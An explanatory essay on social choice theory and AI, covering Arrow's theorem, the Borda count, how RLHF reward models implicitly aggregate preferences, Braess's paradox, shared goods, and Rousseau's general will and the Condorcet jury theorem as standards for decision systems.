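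Majority voting fails on ordering because majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the rest z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. This doesn't happen in every group. It cannot happen when the options lie along a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite. It also doesn't happen in the town, where A beats each of the other timetables by 60 votes to 40. Arrow's theorem rules out only a rule that a designer could install once and trust to meet all five conditions whatever people's rankings turn out to be.

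The Borda count violates independence. With four options, each person's ranking gives three points to the first, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. If residents rank the timetables by how good each one is for them, C wins with 220 points, ahead of A with 180, B with 150 and D with 50. Without B and D, A beats C by 60 to 40, although no resident has changed their mind about A or C.

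The Borda count also rewards misreporting. The sixty residents who want A could rank D, their least favorite, second and C last. A would then win with 180 points to D's 170. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can manipulate every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner, and can pick any of at least three options, in this way for some combination of rankings.

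Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility remains even if each person's welfare is measured on a cardinal scale, which records how strongly they feel, as long as nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Comparing welfare between people makes other rules possible. If one can compare the size of gains and losses, one can maximise the sum of welfare. If one can compare levels of welfare, and so tell who is worst off, one can use maximin.

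| Rule | What it needs to know | A | B | C | D | Selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of benefits | Sizes of gains and losses, compared between people | 720 | 600 | 710 | 500 | A |
| Borda count | Each person's ranking | 180 | 150 | 220 | 50 | C |
| Lowest benefit to anyone | Levels of benefit, compared between people | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | B |

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that applies when both gains and levels can be compared. Under added conditions, such as treating everyone alike and not always letting the best-off person have their way, only two types of rule remain. One maximises the sum, except perhaps in how it breaks ties, and the other is a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. For the town, this leaves A and B. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, so whoever picks the rule has to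 make a moral judgment about whether large benefits to sixty people justify leaving ten with nothing.

### Reward models trained on pooled comparisons

The developers of chatbots face the same choice, and can make it without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a single score, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of people preferring response $a$ to response $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

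$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

This works when people share a standard and sometimes make mistakes. When their standards differ, the developer is also aggregating their preferences, intentionally or not.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the implicit rule is the Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs equally common, and lets the model give each response any score. The model then ranks responses by the average probability that each is preferred to the others. A proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains this by showing that, at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual rate. Since the predicted rate increases with the score, a response that wins more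 often on average gets a higher score.

If the town's residents compared timetables in pairs, C would win 73% of its comparisons, A 60%, B 50% and D 17%. A reward model trained on their answers would give C the highest score, even though most residents prefer A to every alternative and A has the largest total benefit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that, of 100 users, 80 each lose 1 unit by reading about the grant and 20 each gain 20. Mentioning it produces a net benefit of 320 units, but 80 of the 100 users would prefer a response that leaves it out.

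Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons, because the comparisons do not contain enough information. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a fault, since serving the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

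Researchers tested a related case on a public dataset in which some comparisons were about which response was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds scored the harmful response higher for 25% of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers then trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range, which penalises responses that people disagree about. This cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions and reduced accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment measured reward models rather than finished chatbots, and the disagreement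 came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values. Still, it shows that pooling judgments can hide a conflict that another method detects in the same data.

Halpern and colleagues describe further limits of pooled training, including sensitivity to near-duplicates. This matters because language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer. If the town adds a timetable that differs from A by one minute on one route, and everyone ranks it just below A, the Borda winner changes from C to A, by 280 points to 260, although the residents' views of the original timetables haven't changed. Procaccia and colleagues have designed a version of the training objective that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but somebody has to define when two responses count as similar.

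Another limit is that a real reward model has to generalise, so it scores all responses with the same parameters and cannot score each one independently. Ge and colleagues proved that in a simple model of this kind, the fitted scores can rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first. The result does not show that this happens often.

Halpern and colleagues also explain why collecting more data of the same kind will not show how strongly people feel. If each person makes one comparison, a population in which everybody is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations, under certain assumptions about the structure of their preferences. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and trains the chatbot to produce responses that do well against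 any alternative in direct comparisons. Under standard assumptions about how people choose, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on total welfare when each person makes one comparison. In the town, it would select timetable A, which beats every other timetable.

A step that looks like data cleaning can change the aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues report that, before training, many developers replace the split of opinion on each pair of responses with the majority's choice. Responses are then ranked by how many majority contests they win, which in the town example selects A instead of C.

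### Who chooses the rule

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should make such choices deliberately and draw on social choice theory, the field to which Arrow's theorem belongs. It proposes using the theory to address questions such as who should provide input, what kind of feedback to collect, and how to combine and use it. The paper applies the same approach to systems trained on a written list of principles, where developers must decide how to combine diverse views into one representative list.

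Two papers give reasons to doubt that aggregating people's views can settle the moral questions. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) argues that designers must decide who counts as a member of society, how to measure their values and how to combine them. Designers cannot defer to society's aggregate values on these points, because the aggregate doesn't exist until they have decided. They could also abuse each decision, for example by including only allies, asking loaded questions or drawing group boundaries to favour one side. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue against Conitzer and colleagues that aggregating people's judgments only moves moral theory elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

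The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since anyone who asks who should have a say, and by what rule, already accepts that there is something to decide. Social choice theory helps developers understand that pooled training amounts to a Borda count and what that implies. But Seth Baum is right about the circularity, as the town illustrates. Suppose the residents choose between the three rules in the table, knowing that the sum leads to A, the Borda count to C and maximin to B. If they choose the rule with the largest total benefit, they get the sum. If they use a Borda count, they get the Borda count, with 130 points to 120 for the sum and 50 for maximin. If they choose the rule that is best for whoever does worst, they get maximin.

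## Interests that people share and goods they can only have together

Totals, vote counts and maximin all start with a separate figure or ranking for each person and combine them by a rule. Some philosophers define a collective interest without combining individual figures or rankings. On one account, it is whatever is in everybody's interest compared with some alternative, so individual interests overlap there. On another, it consists of the interests people have because they belong to the same community, along with the facilities they maintain to serve those interests. A third account includes goods that exist only between people, such as a shared language or mutual trust. Thakkar (2025), in *Common Good for APSA*, suspects that several concepts of the common good are coherent and that the right one depends on the purpose, so accepting one of these accounts need not mean rejecting the others.

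### What is in everyone's interest

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave the best-known version of the overlap account in *Political Argument* (1965). He defined the public interest as "those interests which people have in common qua members of ...", where "qua" means "as". *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) explains the idea by analogy with farmers. A policy is in the interest of farmers if it is in the interest of each farmer as a farmer, so it is not enough that most farmers gain or that their total income rises. The claim also depends on the available alternatives, so saying that a timetable is in the public interest is incomplete without knowing what the town would have instead.

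The simplest version of overlap leaves out the phrase about members of the public and requires a unanimous gain, meaning a change that leaves every person or group better off than a stated starting point. The table shows how much each resident would gain or lose if the town changed from its present timetable, D, and if it already had C and changed from that. Each cell gives the figures for the groups of 60, 30 and 10, in that order.

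| Starting point | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C | Change to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | +5, −1, −5 | +1, +1, +1 | +3, +2, −3 | – |
| C | +2, −3, −2 | −2, −1, +4 | – | −3, −2, +3 |

Only B is better than D for every resident, although A and C have much higher totals. Checking for a unanimous gain takes far less information than calculating a total. Each resident only has to know whether B is better for them than D, and nobody has to compare one resident's benefit with another's.

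Starting from C, however, no change is a unanimous gain. If an earlier council had adopted C, the test would reject B, even though the residents and their interests were the same. It would also reject any move away from A, because the sixty would lose something. Software that accepts only unanimous gains therefore preserves whatever arrangement it inherits, including one that leaves ten people with nothing. In *An old debate renewed*, Galston (2007) considers this the deepest objection to such a test. He quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if the initial distribution is highly unjust, it may be in the public interest for some people to lose.

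A more practical objection is that hardly any public decision benefits everyone. Economists often relax the test, so that a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose residents can transfer units of benefit to one another at no cost, perhaps through fares. A then passes against D, because sixty residents gain 300 units and the other forty lose 80. It also passes against C, with gains of 120 and losses of 110, and against B, with gains of 240 and losses of 120. Under this assumption, the relaxed test is equivalent to summing benefits, because it always favours the option with the highest total.

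Galston points out that hypothetical compensation is unlikely to satisfy the losers. If the sixty actually pay, everyone can gain by moving from D to A. Each of the sixty could give up 2 units, which would leave them with 8 and give everyone else 6. Payments can also make everyone better off under A than under C, but the ten would then need only slightly more than the 2 units they get under C. Starting from D, they would need more than 5. Payments therefore make agreement possible in more cases, but how much each group can demand still depends on the starting point. Payments also do not help if people care about their relative position, since the sixty would have more than everyone else, whereas under D all residents are equal.

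### A road that slows everyone down

Overlap between people's interests is most useful when their individual decisions leave everybody worse off. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described an example in 1968, now known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns and can choose between two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers divide evenly, because if one route had more traffic it would be slower and some would switch. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's journey takes 65 minutes.

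The authorities now open a free connecting road, short enough that its travel time is negligible, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. A navigation app gives each driver the fastest route for that driver. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 on a wide one. The app therefore sends everybody along both narrow roads, and the journey takes 80 minutes. No driver can save time by ignoring the advice, since switching to either wide road would make the journey 85 minutes. Yet everyone's journey takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the connecting road opened.

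Closing the connecting road would shorten every driver's journey. An app that takes the other drivers' routes as given and improves one journey at a time will not find this improvement, however accurate its forecasts are. The paradox depends on the amount of traffic, so it is not a general argument against building roads or giving personal advice. With 2,000 drivers, the same road would cut everyone's journey from 55 minutes to 40.

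If the only options are closing the road and leaving it open to everyone, the option with the lower total travel time is also in the drivers' shared interest. Closing the road cuts the total from 320,000 driver-minutes to 260,000 and shortens every journey. An operator who minimised the total would therefore serve all the drivers, while one who minimised each driver's journey separately would not.

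The two can diverge if the app can also ration the connecting road. Suppose $x$ drivers use it and the rest divide evenly between the original routes. Each narrow road then carries $2{,}000 + x/2$ drivers, and the total travel time is

$$T(x) = \frac{2\,(2{,}000 + x/2)^2}{100} + 45\,(4{,}000 - x)$$

This is lowest when $x = 500$.

| Use of the connecting road | Journey for those who use it | Journey for everyone else | Total driver-minutes |
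|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | – | 65 | 260,000 |
| Open to all 4,000 drivers | 80 | – | 320,000 |
| Open to 500 drivers a day | 45 | 67.5 | 258,750 |

Compared with closing the road, rationing shortens the trip by 20 minutes for 500 drivers and lengthens it by two and a half minutes for the other 3,500. The app could pick a different 500 each day. Each driver would get the short cut one day in eight and average about 64.7 minutes, so over time every driver would do slightly better than if the road were closed. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* criticises the economist John Hicks for expecting inequalities to even out over a long series of policies whose winners could compensate the losers. It objects that the same people might keep losing. A rota prevents this among the drivers, provided they follow the app's instructions on days when it assigns them the slower route.

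A rota cannot do the same for people who live beside the road. Suppose the connecting road goes through a village of 100 people, and the noise and danger from 500 cars are as bad for each of them as losing ten minutes a day. Rationing saves the drivers 1,250 minutes in total and harms the villagers by the equivalent of 1,000. Sending the cars through therefore gives a better total even when the villagers are fully counted, but it is not in the interest of everyone affected, because the villagers are worse off every day. If the app counts only driving time, its total leaves out the harm to the villagers.

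### Interests people have as members of a community

A villager who commutes has an interest in a quiet street, and she shares with everyone who travels an interest in a road network that works. Her net interest is what remains after weighing the two against each other. Barry counts the interest she has as a member of the public, which is her interest in the network, and sets aside her special stake in the street. Without some such restriction, almost nothing would be in the public interest, since someone nearly always has a private reason to prefer the alternative. In *The common good*, Pettit (2009) also rejects common net interests and relies on the interests people have as members of the public.

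Held objected that Barry gives net interests no role, although people asserting their interests would appeal to them and would be justified in doing so. Her objection is strong if the public interest is meant to settle what to do, because learning that the traffic benefits a villager in another capacity does not make up for the sleep she loses. The objection is weaker if the public interest is one consideration among several. The council could agree that opening the road is in the public interest and still decide that it is unfair to the village, or that the village deserves compensation.

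In *The Public Interest*, Boot (2024) proposes a definition for use in law, under which something is in the public interest if it increases people's opportunities to pursue and realise the permissible ends that they all share as equal members of the public. His paper opens with the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries asked people to accept limits on their privacy for the sake of a contact-tracing app. By his definition, such an app would be in the public interest if it helped everyone pursue shared ends, presumably including protection from disease, and the number of downloads would matter only as evidence of whether it did.

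In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, Hussain and Kohn (2024) describe the common good as a set of facilities and the shared interests they serve. Members of a community have an obligation to one another to maintain these facilities because they serve interests that all members have. The facilities may be natural, such as clean air, or institutions, such as courts and schools. The interests are abstract, meaning that different facilities could serve them, and every member has them to a similar degree.

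A bus network can be part of the common good if residents owe it to one another to keep it running, even though a seat on a bus is not a public good in the economist's sense. Economists generally call a good public if one person's use does not reduce another's and nobody can be kept from using it. A bus seat meets neither condition, because a passenger takes it up and the driver can refuse to let someone board.

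This obligation distinguishes the common good from total welfare. Suppose a town could produce more benefit by giving its bus budget to a larger town. Someone who maximises welfare impartially would have to favour the gift. But residents who owe each other a way of getting around have a reason to keep their buses, just as parents have a reason to feed their own children whether or not the food would do more good elsewhere.

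For Hussain and Kohn, perhaps the most important disagreement about the common good is between communal and distributive conceptions of it. On a communal conception, citizens set aside their private and sectional interests and consider only the interests they have as citizens. Someone judging a change in trade rules would ask how it affects national security or the productivity of the economy, and ignore its effect on their own industry. On a distributive conception, citizens take account of the competing interests of different groups and use a principle to decide how far shared facilities should serve each group. One such principle is Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

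On the communal view, everyone in a family whose house is on fire should try to save it, without arguing about whose bedroom gets the most water. Similarly, a navigation service that holds drivers back to let an ambulance through serves an interest they share, because any of them might need an ambulance one day. But some decisions are almost entirely about how to divide something. Rawls favoured reasoning from interests common to all citizens as far as possible, and using the difference principle mainly when those interests could not settle the matter.

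This suggests that whether the town should have a bus network is largely a communal question, since everyone has an interest in being able to get around. That interest also counts against timetable A, because a network that gives ten residents no benefit is hardly a common facility. It helps much less in choosing between B and C, since both give everyone some benefit and the groups want different things. Applying the difference principle would mean choosing B, although Rawls intended the principle for the basic institutions of a society.

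Hussain and Kohn say that most conceptions of the common good also require people to reason in a certain way. A judge who rules correctly only to earn her salary does not respond to her fellow citizens in the right way. Presumably, neither does a bus company that serves a town well only because the necessary routes happen to be profitable. A welfare maximiser who doubts that motives matter when the results are the same still has a practical reason to care about them, because private incentives sometimes fail to support the common good. During the Watergate scandal, for example, US Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Nixon. Similarly, an operator who cares only about boardings has no incentive to notice when boardings no longer reflect the town's needs.

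The requirement allows some steps to be taken without thinking about the common good. Hegel thought that buyers and sellers could follow prices and consider only their own affairs, as long as political institutions governed the market with common interests in mind. On a similar view, a town could let bus-scheduling software maximise a narrow metric if the people who set its limits reasoned about what the buses were for. Marx objected that people coordinated by prices never reason together about what they are doing. The same objection would apply to residents who receive a timetable and never discuss its purpose.

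Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good*, applies this framework to AI and argues that AI methods can form part of a facility but are not themselves an interest. She found that initiatives for AI and "social good" typically define that good by subject area, by partners such as charities and governments, or by United Nations goals. None of these definitions guarantees that a system serves everyone it affects. For example, software that chose timetable A for a town council would be a transport project with a government partner, but it would still leave ten residents without a useful bus.

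### Goods that exist only between people

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" that some goods do not break down into goods for individuals. *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Rights* summarises his contrast between these irreducibly social goods and convergent goods, which do break down this way. A flood wall is a convergent good because, although a town has to build it for everyone at once, it benefits each household separately by keeping its home dry.

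A language is different because its words have meaning only against a background that its speakers share. Someone who knew a language that nobody else knew could not use it to tell another person a joke or make them a promise. Taylor also had in mind goods that consist partly in a common understanding of their value. Friendship, for example, partly consists in both people recognising it and caring about it, so two people who like each other but don't know the feeling is mutual are not friends.

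Mutual trust has a similar structure. It exists when people rely on one another's word and know that others rely on theirs. Suppose a news feed serves a town with two political camps, and its operator adds up readers' ratings of their feeds. A new ranking shows each camp accurate but unrepresentative stories about dishonest members of the other. Readers find these stories interesting, so the total rises, but people in each camp become less willing to believe anything the other says. The total does not reflect this loss, because readers were rating the stories and not their relations with their neighbours.

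The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues is some evidence that a ranking can satisfy readers while relations between groups get worse. Readers slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall but felt worse about their political opponents. However, they did not prefer the political tweets it selected, so the study does not show that they willingly gave up trust for a better feed.

The operator could respond by asking each reader how many other residents they trust and adding up the answers. Suppose everyone says 49. In one town, each person trusts the 49 others in their own camp and nobody in the other. In another, each person trusts 49 people spread across both camps. The totals are identical, but only in the second town could residents usually find someone whom both sides of a political dispute believed. A measure of who trusts whom would distinguish the towns. Trust can therefore be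 measured, but a useful measure has to describe relations between people as well as the number of people each one trusts.

An experiment that changes only some people's feeds could also miss a loss of trust, because the comparison group lives among the same neighbours. Researchers could detect the loss by changing the feed for whole towns and comparing towns, though they would need many towns to separate the feed's effect from other differences between them.

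An individualist can reply that social goods matter only because of what they do for people. Boot's paper opens with a line from Camus's *The Plague*, in which the character Rambert says that the public good is made of each person's happiness. If a language disappeared and nobody's life was worse for it, it is hard to say what the loss would be. Trust among companies that fix prices together is harmful, and the natural explanation is that it harms their customers. There are also political reasons for caution. Galston recounts that American political scientists after the Second World War distrusted talk of a social whole partly because totalitarian movements had used it to justify sacrificing individuals.

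One can accept that all value lies in individual lives without thinking that a system can score those lives separately. Let $x_i$ stand for what a system gives person $i$, such as a feed or a route, and $u_i$ for how good that person's life is. The individualist's view is compatible with either of these totals:

$$\sum_i u_i(x_i) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_i u_i(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n)$$

A sum of individual interests can treat each person's benefit as depending only on what that person receives, or as depending on what everyone receives. The second kind of sum can include the effects of other people's feeds on how far people trust one another. Harsanyi's theorem allows it, since the theorem's outcomes can describe the whole situation of a society. Trust and language are therefore counterexamples only to sums whose terms engineers can calculate one person at a time. A feed maximises that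 kind of sum when it ranks posts by each reader's predicted reactions, and the navigation app had the same flaw in how it handled traffic.

Taylor's argument raises a further difficulty for the second total, because a language or culture helps to form what people value. Suppose a council's chatbot answers in the majority language because bilingual residents get slightly faster replies that way, and other services do the same. After two generations, hardly anyone speaks the minority language. The grandparents regard this as one of the worst things that happened to the town, but their grandchildren, who never learned the language, do not miss it. The total would show a large loss by the grandparents' standard and almost none by the grandchildren's.

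## The general will and the common good as standards for a decision system

When grandparents and grandchildren judge the loss of a language by different standards, more precise figures about each of them won't settle how much the town has lost. The members of a community could instead decide together what their shared interest requires. The best-known theory of this kind is in *The Social Contract* (1762), by the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

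### The will of all and the general will

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, Rousseau contrasts the will of all, which is the sum of people's private wills, with the general will, which concerns only the common interest. Each citizen has both a private will and the general will. A shopkeeper may privately want every bus to stop outside her shop but, as a citizen, want a network that works for the whole town. Rousseau holds that the general will is always right, but that the people can be deceived about what is good for them.

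Rousseau then makes the puzzling claim that if one takes the private wills and removes "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains as "the sum of the differences". One way to make sense of this is to treat each person's will as a list of demands. Suppose three residents live on different streets. All want an evening bus, and each also wants buses moved to their own street from the other two.

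| | Evening bus | Street 1 | Street 2 | Street 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident of street 1 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Resident of street 2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Resident of street 3 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Sum | +6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The private demands cancel, leaving the evening bus, only because they are balanced. If the first two residents make a pact, and each now demands +2 for both of their streets and −4 for the third, the sums become +6 for the evening bus, +3 for each of their streets and −6 for the third. This fits Rousseau's warning about factions. He wanted a state to have none or, failing that, many of roughly equal size. In the town choosing a timetable, sixty residents have the same travel needs, so their private demands would outweigh everyone else's even without a pact.

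In the chapter *Voting*, Rousseau writes that "the general will is found by counting votes". The assembly asks citizens whether a proposed law conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. In his view, a citizen who sells his vote answers the wrong question, because he says what benefits some person or party instead of what benefits the state. Someone who votes honestly and loses was mistaken about the general will. Rousseau adds that this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will, and he recommends larger majorities for graver questions and smaller ones for urgent questions.

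Agreement alone doesn't impress Rousseau. He recalls that under the emperor Otho, Roman senators all cursed Otho's rival Vitellius, but made enough noise that Vitellius could never find out what each of them had said.

Commentators disagree about what citizens are trying to discover when they vote in this way. Their answers would require a decision system to use very different data.

### A deal that everyone would want enforced

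Runciman and Sen (1965) use the prisoner's dilemma to interpret the two wills in *Spiele, Gerechtigkeit und der allgemeine Wille*, the German translation of their English article. A prosecutor questions two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets two years in prison for a lesser offence. If both confess, each gets six. If only one confesses, he gets one year and the other gets ten. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first prisoner's sentence in years.

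| | Second prisoner stays silent | Second prisoner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner stays silent | 2, 2 | 10, 1 |
| First prisoner confesses | 1, 10 | 6, 6 |

Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other confesses, the sentence falls from ten years to six, and if the other stays silent, it falls from two years to one. Two self-interested prisoners will therefore both confess and serve six years each, although both would prefer to serve two. Letting them talk beforehand makes no difference, because each would still gain by breaking a promise to stay silent. Both therefore have reason to want a third party to stop them both from confessing.

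On this reading, each prisoner's private will favours confessing and his general will favours silence. Runciman and Sen think this gives a clear sense to Rousseau's notorious phrase about forcing people to be free. The reading doesn't require anyone to have a second, nobler set of values, since both prisoners want only a short sentence throughout. The two wills differ because both prisoners do worse by acting separately than they would under an enforced agreement. Closing the connecting road in Braess's example is the same kind of agreement, made among 4,000 drivers.

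The general will in this sense never requires a lasting sacrifice from anyone, which makes it attractive but limits what it can decide. Runciman and Sen imagine a country where some people own cars with the steering wheel on the left and others own cars with it on the right. Everyone would rather have any rule about which side of the road to drive on than no rule, but the two groups prefer different rules. The general will requires a rule but doesn't determine which one. Runciman and Sen suggest that people could decide by majority vote or by tossing a coin, because everybody would accept such a procedure to avoid deadlock.

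Where one person can gain only if another loses, this general will does not favour any option unless the loser benefits in the long run. Runciman and Sen give the example of a progressive income tax. People might all have agreed to it before they knew what they would earn, which would make it just on Rawls's theory. But there is no general will in favour of the tax if it leaves somebody worse off than they would be without it, so the general will covers less than justice does.

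### A majority's judgment about the common interest

On a second interpretation, Rousseau literally means that voters are giving an opinion about a fact. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, attribute three claims to him: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and their votes are the most reliable way to find it when they vote on what they believe it to be. They connect these claims to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

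Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose each of $n$ voters, where $n$ is odd, has the same probability $p$ of answering correctly and votes independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This probability approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time.

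| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If the theorem applies, someone on the losing side has a good reason to suspect that she was wrong, and the reason is stronger when the margin is larger. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 51 to 50 has only a 60% chance of being right, because all but one of the votes cancel out. A majority of 55 to 46 has about a 97% chance. That would justify Rousseau's advice to require larger majorities for graver questions.

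The last column of the table shows the main worry. In the exchange *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), Jeremy Waldron points out that if voters are more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Condorcet thought that prejudice could make voters worse than chance, and that very large assemblies were likely to contain many prejudiced people. Waldron hopes that discussion will improve their judgment, and he argues that it need not destroy their independence. On his account, voters lose their independence when one votes a certain way because another does, but not when one persuades another with an argument.

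In the same exchange, David Estlund examines factions. If five of nine voters always follow the majority among themselves, the chance of a correct decision falls from 73% to 68%. He considers it at least as important that members of a faction now ask what is good for the faction instead of what is good for everyone. The pooled votes are then no longer judgments on a single question.

Most of the data that decision systems use do not record people's judgments about the common interest. A person who clicks on a post, for example, has not judged that it serves that interest. Facebook came closer to Rousseau's question, whether a proposal conforms to the general will, when it asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. But training a model to predict how other users would answer does not add independent judgments, because the predictions are based on the answers of those who did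 respond and repeat their errors.

Software could also give more weight to voters who are more often right. In their reply, Grofman and Feld describe a result that the best weight for an independent voter is proportional to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the voter's chance of being right. For nine voters, of whom three are right 90% of the time and six are right 60% of the time, these weights raise the chance of a correct decision to 97%, from 91% with equal weights. But setting the weights requires knowing how often each voter is right. A weather service can measure this by checking its forecasters against the weather, but there is no list of correct answers about the common interest to check voters against.

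*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) argues that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will and is not just strong evidence of it. If so, nobody can use the jury theorem to show that the majority is reliable, because there is no independent answer that the majority could get wrong.

### The interests people have as citizens

Other philosophers look for the general will in what people share by living under the same laws. Frederick Neuhouser (1993) connects it with every citizen's interest in not depending on another person's will. Gopal Sreenivasan (2000) places more weight on procedure. He identifies the general will with the decision a community reaches when its deliberation meets certain constraints, and denies that it is simply an intention to promote the common good.

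One such constraint could lead self-interested people to consider everybody. Waldron notes that Rousseau gives the assembly only questions that affect all citizens, and leaves decisions about particular people to officials. A citizen voting on a law that will also bind her has to consider what living under it would be like. If the town voted on how long anyone should have to wait for a bus, a resident could not demand a short wait for herself without demanding it for everyone.

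A personalised feed makes a different decision for each user, so its individual rankings correspond to the work of Rousseau's officials. Only the rule that produces the rankings, including the objective function, could express a general will. But a rule worded to apply to everyone can still favour a few. Grofman and Feld cite the American income tax code, where provisions with general wording sometimes benefited a single company. Similarly, a rule that gives extra buses to "any stop next to a building with over 500 employees" would be general in form even if the town had only one such building.

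### Azuma's general will without debate

In *General Will 2.0* (2011, English translation 2014), the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma takes literally Rousseau's remark that the general will would always emerge if well-informed citizens deliberated without communicating with one another. Azuma compares the will of all to a sum of plain numbers and the general will to a sum of vectors, which can cancel because they have directions. Online services already record what millions of people search for, buy and write. He thinks these records could reveal a general will that includes wishes people would never express in a debate.

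Azuma wants politicians and experts to keep deliberating rather than let a database govern. They would see the public's recorded wishes as they deliberated and would have to work within the limits those wishes set. The proposal has an advantage over assemblies because it includes people who have no time for meetings or who dislike speaking in public.

Behaviour logs are a poor guide to the general will on Runciman and Sen's reading. A log of the prisoners' behaviour would contain two confessions, and a log of the drivers' would show all 4,000 using the connecting road. The logs record what people do given what everyone else is doing, but the general will in this sense is what they would do under an enforced agreement, so collecting more logs would not help.

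The records also fail to satisfy the conditions of the jury theorem. People who search and shop are not answering a question about the common interest, and their choices are not independent when rankings based on other people's behaviour influence what they see. Azuma's case for avoiding debate also needs stronger support than Rousseau's text provides. Estlund observes that even if isolated citizens would always find the general will, citizens who talk might find it too. Waldron adds that Rousseau contrasts the lack of communication with factions and intrigue, so Rousseau may not have been objecting to ordinary discussion.

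The records might still contain some evidence of the interests people share as citizens. If private wishes balanced as neatly as those of the three residents, they would cancel out in a large enough dataset and leave something like the evening bus. But shared interests often leave no trace in the data. People benefit from mutual trust and clean air without clicking on anything, and someone who relies on the courts may never visit one. Azuma's idea is therefore most plausible in the role he gives it, as a check on officials who might otherwise ignore the public, and much less plausible as a source of objectives for software.

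### The citizen who voted no

In *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, Philip Pettit (2019) doubts that any version of the general will can justify exercising power over those who voted against it. He starts from the republican idea that a person is free if nobody else dominates them. A slave with a kind master may do almost anything he likes, but he remains unfree because he can do it only while the master allows it. A state that taxes, forbids and punishes might dominate its citizens in the same way, even if it treats them well. Good results cannot remove this domination, because a benevolent despot could also achieve them.

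As Pettit reads Rousseau, a citizen who obeys a law that expresses the general will is obeying her own will. Pettit compares her to someone who wants to stop drinking, so he gives a friend the key to the liquor cabinet and agrees to pay a fee if he asks for it back. When he later wants a drink and the fee deters him, he is still acting on his own lasting will.

The analogy fails when the citizen disagrees. The drinker knows his lasting will because he formed it himself and told his friend. A citizen who thinks a law is against the common interest, and votes against it, has to learn from the count that she favoured it all along. Pettit finds this implausible even if the assembly is well informed and impartial. He also doubts that a real assembly would be either, or that the losing side could tell if it were. Majorities can also contradict themselves on connected questions, so a consistent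 assembly must sometimes overrule a majority.

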